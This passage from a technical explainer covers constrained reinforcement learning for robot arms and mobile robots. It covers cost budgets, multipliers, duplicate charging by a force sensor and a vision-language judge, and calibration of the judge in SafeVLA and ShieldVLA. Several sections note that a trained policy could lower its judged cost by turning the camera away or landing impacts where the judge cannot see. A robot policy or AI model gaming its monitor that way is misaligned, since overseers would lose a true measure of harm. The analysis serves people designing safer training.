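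Yu and colleagues add a second signal, an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after penalties. The multiplier becomes positive when this average and the ordinary average together exceed the budget, which can happen before the policy is over budget. On first-person visual tasks, their method met the cost budget and scored more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings. Each task had a single cost, so the result does not show how two such multipliers would interact.

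### Checking a rate of one breakage in a thousand

Estimates of how often rare physical events occur are noisy when batches are small. Suppose the budget allows one broken glass per 1,000 episodes and each batch contains 100 episodes. A policy that breaks glasses at exactly that rate breaks none in 90% of batches (0.999¹⁰⁰). In most of the others it breaks one, so the measured rate is ten times the limit. A policy that breaks glasses at five times the permitted rate still breaks none in 61% of batches.

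To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a designer who sees no breakages needs n episodes, where

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995.

Running the roughly 3,000 episodes required, at 20 seconds each, takes almost 17 hours of continuous operation. A single breakage raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes. The policy must also stay the same throughout, but training changes it after every batch.

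A judge that scores every frame produces 40,000 scores from 100 episodes of 400 frames, so its average is much steadier, but it can still be biased. At the error rates Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had when compared with the contact log, the judge would flag 4.8% of frames for a policy with no violations and 5.8% for one with violations in 2% of frames. More episodes would make those percentages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to the true rates of 0% and 2%.

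It is therefore probably better to train on a more frequent physical event, such as a force above the limit, and use the breakage rate only to test the finished policy.

### Working on one constraint at a time

Some methods need no multipliers. CRPO (2021) improves the reward while the policy is within its budgets and otherwise reduces the cost of one violated constraint. Handling one constraint per update can be inefficient, according to *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), which instead combines the gradients of all the constraints. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which mainly concerns overlapping and conflicting constraints, CRPO learned a high-reward but unsafe policy when the constraints were imbalanced.

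A judged cost and a measured cost are likely to be imbalanced. If the code always picks the most violated constraint, the choice depends on how it measures violation. If the physical cost is 9 with a budget of 3, and the semantic cost is 16 with a budget of 8, the semantic cost is further over budget in units (8 against 6), but the physical cost is further over in proportion (three times its budget against twice). A judge with many false alarms could also make the semantic constraint the most violated one in every batch, and training would then never act on the force constraint.

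*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) alternates between maximising reward within a loose cost budget and minimising cost without losing that reward. The cost reached in the second step becomes the next budget. If training settles at the wrong cost, a further stage moves the budget towards the one the designer wanted. In simulated navigation and four-legged walking, the method earned more reward than common alternatives under the same budget.

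The method is described for only one cost. With two, the designer would have to choose which to minimise. They might minimise the measured force and keep the judge's cost under a fixed budget. The loose early budgets also allow violations during training, which matters less in a simulator than with real glasses.

### Remaining budgets as part of the state

A policy that knows how much of each budget is left can become more careful as a budget runs out. On the desk, the robot would start with a vector of remaining budgets, (3, 8). After two steps of excessive force and five steps above the laptop, the vector would be (1, 3).

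*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the policy's inputs and replaces the task objective with a large penalty once the budget falls below zero. This is meant to keep every episode within budget, not just the average. With a judge that raises 19 false alarms per episode, even a careful robot would run out of semantic budget before the end. The penalty also stays the same however far the policy goes over budget, so once false alarms have pushed the budget below zero, a safe route and a dangerous one receive the same penalty.

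*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the remaining budget to rule out actions in advance. A critic learns the lowest expected future cost after each action, ignoring the reward, and the policy may choose only actions for which this cost fits the remaining budget. The method learns from recorded data and needs no multiplier. It stayed within budget on all 38 benchmark tasks and had the highest reward among the safe methods on 16. In a test on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, it reduced close encounters to 26%, from 30% for the recorded captains.

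Subtracting each cost from the remaining budget works when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, Brahmanage and Kumar also adjust the budget according to which state the robot reaches. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and an action has no immediate cost but is equally likely to lead to a state where the lowest future cost is 4 or one where it is 0. The expected cost is 2, which leaves 1 to spare. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is the lowest future cost plus that spare 1, which gives 5 in the first state and 1 in the second. These budgets still average 3, so the method guarantees that the expected cost stays within the budget, but individual episodes can exceed it.

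Their appendix extends the method to several costs, with one critic for each, and permits only actions that pass every test. The main experiments use a single cost. With several, a state can count as safe even though no action passes every test. Suppose one unit of each budget remains. Carrying the glass over the laptop would add 2 to the semantic cost and nothing to the physical cost, while going around would add 2 to the physical cost and nothing to the semantic cost. The state counts as safe because the robot can stay within either budget on its own, but neither action stays within both, so the robot would need a rule for which budget to exceed.

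Learning from recordings lets the judge score old videos at any time. In the version for uncertain outcomes, the critics update the budget, so the judge does not have to run on the robot. Wrist force must be recorded by the force sensor during the original run, because the videos cannot replace that measurement.

### Severe episodes within an average budget

Separate budgets on expected cost still allow occasional severe episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, the constrained policies without CLIP exceeded the budget in 39.2% of episodes on the hardest MetaDrive roads. Most of those episodes incurred more than four times the permitted cost.

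A tail limit bounds the average of the worst episodes. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk, which Sootla and colleagues give as

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of [ν + E max(0, X − ν) / (1 − α)],

where X is the cost of an episode. With α at 0.9, this is the average cost of the worst tenth. In the earlier example of ten episodes that met a budget of 3 on average, the CVaR is 30, the cost of the single bad episode.

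Tail limits probably suit the measured cost better than the judged one. The episodes with the highest judged cost may be those with the most false alarms, so the limit would make training concentrate on the judge's worst errors. Tail limits also need more data for either cost, because a limit on the worst tenth of episodes uses only 10 from a batch of 100.

A per-step limit is stricter still. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a limit on every state would in theory need infinitely many multipliers. The paper calls summing all the violations under one multiplier a "naive workaround" and instead uses a network to supply the multipliers.

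Software can also enforce a per-step limit while the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer to a VLA policy. The layer finds the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy a geometric safety condition. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that physical systems often need such safeguards in addition to constrained training. A controller that reads the wrist force hundreds of times a second can react to a force limit during contact. A judge that scores one frame a second is too slow for this, so the designer would have to translate its warnings into geometric constraints beforehand, such as a forbidden zone above the laptop.

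## When one event is charged twice

Suppose the gripper knocks over a bottle on the desk. The wrist force exceeds its limit for one time step, which adds 1 to the total cost. A judge that scores five frames a second then gives each of the next five frames a danger score of 0.8, which adds another 4. The total cost is 5, although the robot made only one mistake.

The judge's share of that total depends on how often the training code queries it:

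| Frames scored in the second after the impact | Judge's charge | Total with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |

If faster hardware lets a designer raise the query rate from 5 to 20 frames a second, the same knock adds more than three times as much cost. Adding the last score again at every step between queries also inflates the cost. Tetteh and Fleming reuse CLIP's scores this way in some runs, but they average the scores over each episode. Averaging removes the dependence on the query rate but dilutes short events. Five frames at 0.8 raise the average of a 400-frame episode by only 0.01.

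Multiplying each score by the time it covers also removes the dependence on the number of scores. Five scores covering 0.2 seconds each and twenty covering 0.05 seconds each then both total 0.8. But the charge still grows while the bottle lies in view. After the impact, the policy can lower the charge by setting the bottle upright, which is useful, but also by just turning the wrist camera away.

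### Overlapping rules in SafeVLA

Written rules can charge an event twice even without a judge. SafeVLA's corner and blind-spot rules both respond to collisions, so a robot in a cramped corner that backs into a chair it saw earlier can violate both and incur a cost of 2. If it instead backs into a handsaw sitting precariously in a dense group of tools, it could violate all five of SafeVLA's rules.

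Zhang and colleagues do not remove these duplicates, since their overall cost is the plain sum of the five rules. They don't report how often two rules fire on the same collision, but their averages for each rule limit how many collisions there could have been. FLaRe, the comparison policy trained only for task success, averaged 7.790 corner charges and 3.730 blind-spot charges per episode. If each rule charges a collision at most once, those charges came from between 7.790 collisions per episode (complete overlap) and 11.520 (no overlap). For SafeVLA the range is 1.090 to 1.625. Even between FLaRe's minimum and SafeVLA's maximum, the reduction is 79%, so double counting cannot account for the improvement.

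A separate test provides some evidence about overlap. For each of five new rules based on GPT-4's proposals, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of violations that the original five rules also flagged:

| Added rule | Violations already flagged |
|---|---|
| Hitting a wall | 100% |
| Improper contact with electrical appliances | 99.50% |
| Getting stuck in or repeatedly hitting a doorway | 99.21% |
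| Making an object fall | 96.66% |
| Spinning or rocking without progress | 95.29% |

Every wall collision also broke an original rule, but many violations of the original rules didn't involve walls. The table doesn't measure overlap among the five original rules, such as between the corner and blind-spot rules.

Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether two alarms must occur at the same time step to count as overlapping. This matters most for spinning, because a robot can spin without colliding with anything, while all the original rules require it to hit, touch or disturb something. Either spinning robots usually bumped into things as well, or the comparison matched alarms over periods longer than one time step.

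Zhang and colleagues interpret the high shares as evidence that their original rules are representative. The shares also imply that adding the new rules to the cost would mostly count violations that the original rules had already caught. FLaRe's costs under the five new rules add up to 8.150 per episode, although the published total is 11.140. Adding 8.150 to its original cost of 13.020 would raise that cost by 63%. If the shares in the table hold for FLaRe, only about 0.3 of the 8.150 would come from violations that the original rules missed.

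### How a duplicate affects the budget

Let C be the expected number of hard impacts per episode and d the number that the designer allows. Suppose a second cost always equals the first. With a summed budget, the policy must satisfy

C + C ≤ d, so C ≤ d/2.

Counting the event twice halves the allowance unless the designer raises the budget to 2d. The effect is larger in the bottle example because each impact adds 5 to the total cost. The summed desk budget of 11 therefore allows two impacts, but would allow eleven if only the sensor's cost counted.

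Raising the budget works only if every impact incurs the same number of charges. Suppose the designer sets it to 55 to allow eleven impacts at 5 each. An impact that the gripper hides from the camera still costs only 1, so a policy could make 55 hidden impacts and stay within budget. Training might therefore teach the robot to land hard where the judge can't detect the impact.

SafeVLA's budget partly corrects for duplicates, because it is 20% of FLaRe's cost under the same rules. If every collision counted twice, the budget would double along with the cost. However, a collision that breaks two rules would still add twice as much cost as one that breaks a single rule.

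With separate budgets, an exact duplicate adds a second condition, C ≤ d, that rules out nothing new. The policy maximises

R − λ₁(C − d) − λ₂(C − d) = R − (λ₁ + λ₂)(C − d),

so only the sum of the multipliers matters. If a single multiplier would settle at 0.5, two can settle at 0.25 each, or at any other split that adds up to 0.5. The best policy is the same.

Training may still behave differently, because both multipliers respond to the same gap:

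λ₁ + λ₂ ← λ₁ + λ₂ + 2α(C − d).

With 9 impacts, a budget of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the combined multiplier rises by 1.2 per batch instead of 0.6. It also falls twice as fast once the policy is under budget, so the duplicate acts like a doubled step size and makes overshoot more likely. Halving both step sizes corrects this.

The acceleration is much greater when the costs have different units. Suppose the judge charges 4 for every impact and the designer sets its budget to 4d, so that both budgets still allow the same number of impacts. The judge's gap is then 4(C − d), and its multiplier rises four times as fast as the sensor's. Each impact also incurs that multiplier four times. The penalty per impact, λ₁ + 4λ₂, therefore grows by

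α(C − d) + 4 × 4α(C − d) = 17α(C − d)

per batch, or 17 times as fast as with the sensor alone. Dividing each cost by its own budget before training brings the factor back down to 2.

If the two budgets allow different numbers of impacts, the stricter one sets the limit. The semantic budget of 8 on the desk was meant to limit carrying water over the laptop. If every hard landing also adds 4 units of judge cost, two of them use up that budget before the robot has carried any water over the laptop, and the physical budget of 3 has no effect.

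### Dropping constraints with similar gradients

Few duplicates are exact, so some methods look for costs that push the policy in similar directions. The gradient of a cost is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the policy, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the cost. Training uses these numbers to adjust the policy.

Yao, Liu and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, GradS, in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two constraints are redundant if the similarity is at least κ and conflicting if it is at most −σ, both thresholds being chosen by the designer. In their driving example, keeping to the lane is redundant with avoiding a collision but conflicts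 with driving above a minimum speed. These relationships depend on the current policy.

At each policy update, GradS works as follows:

1. It puts the constraints in random order and places the first in a candidate set.
2. It adds each later constraint only if its similarity to every constraint already in the set lies between −σ and κ.
3. It picks one constraint from the set at random.
4. It multiplies that constraint's gradient, already weighted by its multiplier, by the size of the set divided by the total number of constraints.

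Suppose the desk robot has three constraints: the measured force, the judge's impact alarms and the judge's water alarms. The two impact constraints have a similarity of 0.95, above κ, and neither resembles the water constraint. The set then contains the water constraint and whichever impact constraint came first. Each is equally likely to be selected, and the selected one gets a weight of 2/3. Averaged over many updates, the water constraint has a weight of 1/3 and the impact constraints have 1/6 each, so the two impact constraints together count as one.

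GradS also reduces the weight of constraints that don't overlap. With ten unrelated constraints, each has an average weight of 0.1, compared with 1 in an ordinary sum. The multipliers can rise to compensate, but some of the method's benefit may come from these lower weights.

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on simulated robots that followed a circular path or drove to a goal. The two-constraint tasks penalized high speed and either crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle. The three-constraint tasks added a penalty for low speed, which tends to conflict with the other two. Yao and colleagues compared GradS with methods that used all the constraints, one picked at random, or only the most violated one.

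The table shows results for the circular path, averaged over four training algorithms from the published figures for each. The first number is the reward and the second is the worst cost as a multiple of its limit, so a value above 1 is a violation:

| Robot and constraints | GradS | All constraints | One at random | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two | 250, 1.10 | 238, 1.03 | 279, 2.21 | 251, 1.16 |
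| Car, two | 217, 1.11 | 142, 2.05 | 221, 1.76 | 157, 1.01 |
| Drone, two | 367, 0.92 | 230, 0.84 | 425, 2.21 | 242, 0.84 |
| Ball, three | 293, 0.77 | 164, 1.68 | 696, 2.92 | 99, 1.81 |
| Car, three | 197, 0.72 | 22, 2.94 | 213, 1.46 | 5, 2.73 |

The drone with two constraints best illustrates overcaution. With all constraints active, it stayed further below its limits than with GradS but earned 37% less reward. The reward gap was larger on the goal tasks, which used only one training algorithm. With two constraints, a simple point robot earned 16.74 with GradS and 1.54 with all constraints active, while a car earned 30.57 with GradS and 0.18 with all constraints active. For the ball with two constraints, however, GradS made little difference.

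Smaller weights on the constraints probably don't explain these results alone. Picking one constraint at random also gives each a small average weight, but it led to much higher costs on the circular path.

Yao and colleagues also added constraints with similar speed and boundary thresholds to the ball task. GradS performed consistently as the number of constraints grew. Using all the constraints, or only the most violated one, failed to produce safe policies. Choosing constraints at random produced a policy with high reward, but it was unsafe. Near-duplicates distort random choice because they are drawn more often as a group. If four of six constraints concern speed, about two thirds of the updates do too.

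High speed and crossing a boundary are different faults, though slowing down can reduce both. The experiments therefore support removing similar gradients but don't test whether two signals penalize the same event. On the desk, a slower arm might land more gently and also spill less water. GradS could then drop the water constraint for some updates, even though the force sensor would never register a spill.

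Such a constraint may be redundant only temporarily. Once the arm is slow enough, landing the glass more softly requires lowering it differently, while keeping water away from the laptop requires a different route. GradS recalculates the similarities at each update, so it can bring the water constraint back, which would be impossible if a designer had deleted the constraint after an early test.

Yao and colleagues' theory has a related limit. They bound the size of the constraint gradient, but one term in the bound grows with the number of constraints removed and does not shrink with longer training. The proof therefore guarantees only that training comes close to a point where the gradient is zero.

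### Keeping every constraint

Later work has often addressed conflict between gradients. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) discusses GradS alongside methods such as PCGrad, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. Lim and Yoo (2026) deal with duplicates more directly in *LOCU*.

They start from the combined size of the gradients. If a and b are two gradients, each already weighted by its multiplier, then

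|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2a·b.

Two identical gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, two perpendicular ones to a vector of length about 1.41, and two opposite ones to 0. Duplicate costs can therefore dominate an update, and conflicting costs can cancel each other out even when both are over budget.

LOCU uses a linear approximation to find the small policy change that earns the most reward without breaking any constraint. Duplicating a constraint does not restrict the policy change any further. For example, if a constraint permits at most 0.2 more impacts per episode, writing it twice rules out the same policy changes as writing it once.

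Near-duplicates can still make the calculation numerically unstable, so LOCU groups almost parallel gradients and builds its coordinate system from the tightest constraint in each group. It continues to enforce the other constraints.

LOCU skips a constraint for a single update if the constraint has so much room left that no permitted policy change could break it. It also skips constraints with almost no gradient, which could affect a cost for rare breakages.

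Lim and Yoo tested the method on Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot that had to reach goals under six constraints. They then added two looser versions of each constraint, such as tilt limits of 20° and 25° alongside the original 15°, for a total of 18 constraints. The additions left the set of safe policies unchanged, and LOCU kept its reward and met all the constraints at the end of training.

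The overlap changed during training. In the first fifth, an average of 9.5 constraints were active at each update, and 3.8 of them were near-duplicates of others. In the last fifth, 4.9 were active and 2.1 were near-duplicates. A list of redundant constraints made at the start would therefore have become outdated.

Keeping the duplicates doesn't have to add much computing time. In a version that processed constraints in parallel, increasing their number from 6 to 15 lengthened a training run from 10 minutes 19 seconds to 10 minutes 44 seconds.

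Lim and Yoo also criticise GradS for comparing gradients by ordinary angles, because parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects on the robot's actions. They tested GradS with 30 settings of a multiplier controller, with five random seeds each. Only a narrow range of settings kept the boundary cost fairly stable around its limit, so removing similar gradients does not prevent multipliers from overshooting.

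### Ways to charge an event once

Gradient methods work on whole constraints, but a designer can also remove duplicate charges before any gradients are calculated in training. The table shows the results of applying several rules to three events. The second event adds another hard impact half a second after the first impact, within the same five judged frames. In the third, the gripper nudges a bottle off a shelf with a force below the limit, and the judge scores five frames at 0.8 after the bottle lands.

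| Rule | One impact | Two impacts | Bottle falls off shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all charges | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Take the larger charge at each time step | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Take the largest charge in a one-second window | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Let the judge charge only outside sensor coverage | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Assign all impacts to the sensor in advance | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge outside sensor coverage, once per event | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |

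Taking the maximum of the two costs at each time step still counts the event twice here, because the judge's alarms come after the force peak. The maximum has to be taken over the whole event. The two costs also need comparable scales, since a judge score of 0.8 can't be compared directly with a force excess of 40 N.

A time window handles the delay, but it also adds no cost for another impact within the same second, so a policy that has already hit the bottle has no incentive to avoid hitting it again in that time. If each new alarm extends the window, alarms from a bottle that stays on its side could keep the window open and merge every later impact into one event.

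Repeated collisions are common enough to matter. In simulated kitchen tasks, *SafeManip* (2026) found that collision or contact instances with any violation had 3.1 to 4.5 violations on average, whereas most other categories had exactly one. It attributes the higher numbers to policies that keep re-entering the same failure. Merging all the violations in an instance would hide that behaviour.

Merging by object can be more precise. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a driving benchmark, counts repeated overlap between the same two vehicles only once, at the first collision step. On the desk, the equivalent rule would charge once for contact between the gripper and the bottle, and again if the gripper then hit a lamp. The code would have to identify the objects and include a rule for when renewed contact with the same bottle counts as a new event.

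If the judge adds a cost only for harms outside sensor coverage, both impacts are counted, each only once. The judge must then identify each harm, because a single danger score for a frame could reflect the impact, water near the laptop, or both. The designer must also define coverage by what the sensor can measure. A wrist sensor can measure a hard landing of the held glass, but not the impact of a bottle that lands on the table after leaving the gripper.

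Dividing harms in advance is simpler and easier to check. For example, the designer writes a list that assigns hard landings to the force sensor and water above electronics to the judge. But a broad category such as "all impacts" can leave gaps, as it did when the falling bottle was charged zero. A better list would assign falling objects to the judge.

The last rule in the table is probably the best starting point for a robot with both signals. Under this rule, the code groups the judge's alarms into events and then discards any alarms for events that the sensor covers. The code can still record the discarded alarms without charging for them, because they help check the sensor. Even if the judge is slow, the grouping can wait until the end of a batch if every alarm has a time stamp.

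The merged cost should usually go to the time step of the impact. By the judge's last frame, a policy that acts 20 times a second will have taken about 20 more actions, so placing the cost there makes it harder to learn which action caused the damage. SafeVLA puts some of its costs on the last step of a violation, and Zhang and colleagues list better cost assignment as future work.

These rules are mostly untested in training. ReactSim-Bench uses its merging rule to score driving simulations. No published experiment appears to compare several de-duplication rules by training the same robot policy under each.

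### When two charges are right

Two alarms close together may refer to separate faults. Suppose the arm rushes towards a bottle, the judge flags the approach, and the arm hits the bottle half a second later. If the code merges the alarms into a single charge of 1, rushing and then stopping in time costs as much as rushing and hitting the bottle, so braking after the judge's alarm doesn't lower the policy's cost. If the code charges each alarm separately, the near miss costs 1 and the collision costs 2.

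Whether the robot could still have avoided the impact is a reasonable test. An arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs

0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 m

to stop. A reaction delay of 0.05 seconds adds another 2.5 cm, for a total of about 9 cm. If the judge flagged the approach when the bottle was 20 cm away, the arm had room to stop, and the failure to brake was a separate fault. If the first alarm came at 3 cm, the impact was already unavoidable, and one charge is enough.

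The near miss should still count only once per approach. Otherwise, a slow approach that the judge flags in ten frames could receive a higher total cost than a fast one that it flags in two.

*RT-Safe* (2026), which tests agents in a simulation with traffic, provides a precedent by recording a traffic violation and the collision it causes as separate events. This makes sense when a driver runs a red light and then hits a car, because running the light would have been a fault even on an empty road.

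One action can also cause two different harms. For example, a gripper might hit a glass of water, breaking the glass and spilling the water into a laptop. The total cost can include both the impact measured by the force sensor and the spill identified by the judge, since preventing one would not always prevent the other.

Severity is a weaker reason for charging an event twice. Hitting a hot stove in a cramped corner may deserve a higher cost than hitting a wall there, and SafeVLA's rules could produce that result by charging once for the corner and again for the dangerous equipment. But an explicit weight for the stove would be safer, because a weight that results from overlapping rules would change whenever someone edited the corner rule.

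## Calibrating the judge against measured outcomes

Training can also avoid penalizing an impact twice by using only one signal for it. Calibration keeps the judge's score as that signal and uses recorded outcomes to set its scale. For example, if harm followed 30% of the frames with a danger score of 0.8, calibration replaces 0.8 with 0.3.

Tayal and Nambi build ShieldVLA on this idea. They run all their experiments in simulators and record collisions or other safety violations as outcomes, not force readings.

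### From five ratings to a safety margin

The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. In one task it receives images from the camera of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that must drive around an obstacle. The prompt describes several levels of each rating in words. For example, a contact rating of 0.3 means the robot is within about one body length of an obstacle. Tayal and Nambi chose the weights of the five ratings by hand.

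Besides the ratings, the method needs one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The code copies this label to every frame of the episode and fits a logistic curve to the results, a procedure known as Platt scaling:

P(unsafe) = σ(aρ + b).

Here ρ is the weighted sum of the ratings, σ is the logistic function, and the fit chooses a and b. The safety margin of a frame is

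ℓ = −(aρ + b),

which is positive when the fitted probability is below 50% and negative when it is above. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −5. Two frames might then score as follows:

| | Weight | Robot approaching | Robot almost touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Contact | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hidden from view | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lack of room | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
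| Severity ρ | | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| aρ + b | | −1.1 | 2.4 |
| Probability of "unsafe" | | 25% | 92% |
| Margin ℓ | | 1.1 | −2.4 |

The fit gives safe and unsafe labels equal total weight, however rare the unsafe ones are, so its probabilities are not observed frequencies. If 10% of frames carry the unsafe label, a fitted probability of 50% corresponds to a true frequency of 10%. This mismatch is acceptable for a margin, which mainly needs a sensible zero point. To estimate damage in dollars, a designer would have to add ln(0.1/0.9), about −2.2 in this example, to b.

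### The worst margin still to come

Instead of the sum of future costs, ShieldVLA's critic predicts the worst future margin. It uses a method from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works out the states from which a system can still stay safe. For each recorded step, the critic learns to predict

y = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, Q′),

where ℓ is the margin of the current frame, Q′ is the critic's prediction for the next step, and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot in the first frame above keeps driving towards the obstacle, so that Q′ is −2.4. The target is then 0.011 − 2.376, or about −2.4, although the frame itself has a margin of 1.1. If the robot turns away and Q′ is 3, the target is 1.1, because the current frame is now the worst one.

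The critic therefore adds a prediction of what happens later to a judge that evaluates one frame at a time. It also prevents many safe frames from offsetting one bad frame, which can happen with an average.

A gate then sets how each step updates the policy. If the critic's value for the policy's intended action is above a small threshold, between 0.05 and 0.2 depending on the task, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise it leaves out the reward and moves the action towards higher critic values. The weight on this recovery update rises while the average cost is over budget, much like a multiplier, but it has no effect on steps that pass the gate. After training, the robot runs the policy alone, without the judge or the critic.

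The gate accounts for part of the benefit. On the TurtleBot task, success fell from 0.54 to 0.33 and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80 when Tayal and Nambi used the same critic as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier.

### Results in five simulated tasks

The main comparison is with SafeVLA's training method, which uses one summed budget. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode:

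| Task | SafeVLA's method | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 0.22, 2.66 | 0.32, 1.30 |
| TurtleBot | 0.34, 14.6 | 0.54, 6.90 |
| House, navigate | 0.59, 1.82 | 0.68, 1.44 |
| House, fetch an object | 0.34, 8.98 | 0.49, 5.50 |
| Franka arm, reach past a cylinder | 0.34, 13.4 | 0.45, 3.50 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every task. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but they appear to have counted the car's cost as zero. Their table lists it as 1.30, which makes the average reduction 47%.

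The car task can also be used to check the judge, because the simulator provides the exact distance to each obstacle. Training on that distance gave a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, slightly better than the 0.32 and 1.30 from training with the judge. ShieldVLA's results on this task varied between training runs by about as much (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.43), so using the judge may have lost very little. However, the judge probably had the easiest view it could get, because the camera points straight down at round obstacles and nothing hides the gap between car and obstacle the way a gripper hides a plug.

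The gate's threshold seems to matter more here than the source of the margin. In a separate test on the car, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and slightly improved success.

### Rubric scores or a plain collision signal?

If collisions set the judge's scale, a designer might ask why training needs the judge at all. Tayal and Nambi tested this by replacing the calibrated margin with a fixed value of +1 for a safe frame and −5 for a collision. The critic and the gate stayed the same:

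| Task | Collision signal: success, cost | Rubric scores: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 0.31, 2.80 | 0.54, 6.90 |
| House, navigate | 0.65, 1.60 | 0.68, 1.44 |
| House, fetch an object | 0.60, 7.14 | 0.49, 5.50 |
| Franka arm | 0.25, 1.20 | 0.45, 3.50 |

The rubric scores gave higher success in three tasks, but the collision signal gave much lower cost in two of them. The rubric scores were better on both measures only in house navigation, where the difference in success equals one standard deviation across ShieldVLA's training runs.

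Tayal and Nambi explain that the collision signal gives no information until the robot hits something, so the gate fires too early and keeps the policy away from safe states. This explanation fits the results for the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, where the collision signal made the policy more cautious, but not those for the fetching task, where it led to more success and more cost.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge makes a policy safer. The values +1 and −5 are arbitrary, and a different threshold might shift either version towards more success or less cost. Tuning both versions to the same cost and then comparing their success would be more informative.

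It is also mainly a test of gradual against abrupt signals, because outcome labels of much the same kind scaled the rubric scores. A gradual physical signal, such as distance to the nearest object or force below the limit, might help just as much, as the result with exact distances on the car suggests.

### One label for a whole episode

Copying an unsafe episode's label to all its frames marks many harmless frames as unsafe. Suppose 40 of 100 episodes are unsafe, each episode has 100 frames, and each unsafe episode contains 10 dangerous frames. Then 4,000 frames are labeled unsafe, but only 400 are dangerous.

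Even a perfect judge would score poorly against these labels. Of the frames labelled unsafe, 10% are dangerous, and a perfect judge would rank these above every safe frame. The other 90% look just like safe frames, so its AUC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. ShieldVLA's judge had an AUC of 0.548 in house navigation, which is close to chance but, with labels like these, doesn't show whether the judge is good or bad. The judge's prompt may also have lowered its AUC, because it begins by stating that the simulator has detected a collision or violation, even though the judge scored ordinary frames too.

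The bad labels also distort the margin. In this example, harmless frames make up 90% of the frames labelled unsafe and 100% of those labelled safe. A fit that matched both groups would give harmless frames a margin of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. ShieldVLA's threshold for the TurtleBot is 0.1, so ordinary driving would only narrowly pass the gate.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, analysed this kind of label copying. In their method, a safe state counts as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe episodes than in safe ones. On the desk, every episode includes picking up a glass, so if 60% of early episodes end badly, picking up a glass counts as unsafe. The error always makes the estimated cost too high, and it is only guaranteed to disappear when every state has its own label. Labelling shorter segments reduces the error but takes more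 work.

Another remedy is to learn which steps make an episode unacceptable. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) train a network to predict the probability that an episode is still acceptable. The network computes this probability by multiplying one factor per step, and the cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. If the factors are 0.99, 0.98, 0.20 and 0.97, the costs are 0.01, 0.02, 1.61 and 0.03, so the third step accounts for 96% of the total. The network can learn which steps are harmful because harmless steps also appear in accepted episodes.

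Low and colleagues' method kept the average cost within the limit of 25 in all eight simulated control tasks. A simpler network with the same kind of labels exceeded the limit in five of them. The method used the robot's states and actions as inputs, with no model judge, and it assumes that a violation can't be undone later in the episode.

Labeling is easier for a robot with a force sensor, because each reading has a time stamp. If the force exceeds its limit at second 16, the code can label only the frames from second 15 to 16 as unsafe. The designer then needs episode labels only for harm found afterwards, such as a cracked glass.

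### Labels that record only collisions

Better timing does not help with harms that the labels omit. Suppose a designer calibrates the desk judge against wrist force, and 1,000 recorded episodes give these counts:

| | Episodes | Hard impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water passed over the laptop | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Water went around the laptop | 700 | 140 | 20% |

Carrying water over the laptop does not change the probability of a hard impact. A fit with a separate coefficient for each rating would therefore give the water rating a coefficient of about zero, and the judge's calibrated cost would not reflect the danger to the laptop.

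The water rating could even get a negative coefficient. If the route around the laptop is cramped, hard impacts might occur in 10% of the episodes over the laptop and 24% of the others. The robot would then be trained as if water above a laptop were a sign of safety.

ShieldVLA fits a single slope for the weighted total, so it can't switch off an individual rating. Every warning about water in an episode without a collision still counts as a false alarm, which flattens the slope and weakens all the judge's warnings, including those about collisions.

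The calibration data must therefore cover the same harms as the ratings. For water, the designer could ask people to label clips, or could pour water on purpose in a simulator that models damage. Waiting for real spills would take too long at the earlier rate of one spill per 1,000 steps above the laptop. Alternatively, the designer could calibrate only the collision ratings against force and keep the water rating as a separate cost with its own budget.

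### Using the judge's mistakes to write new rubrics

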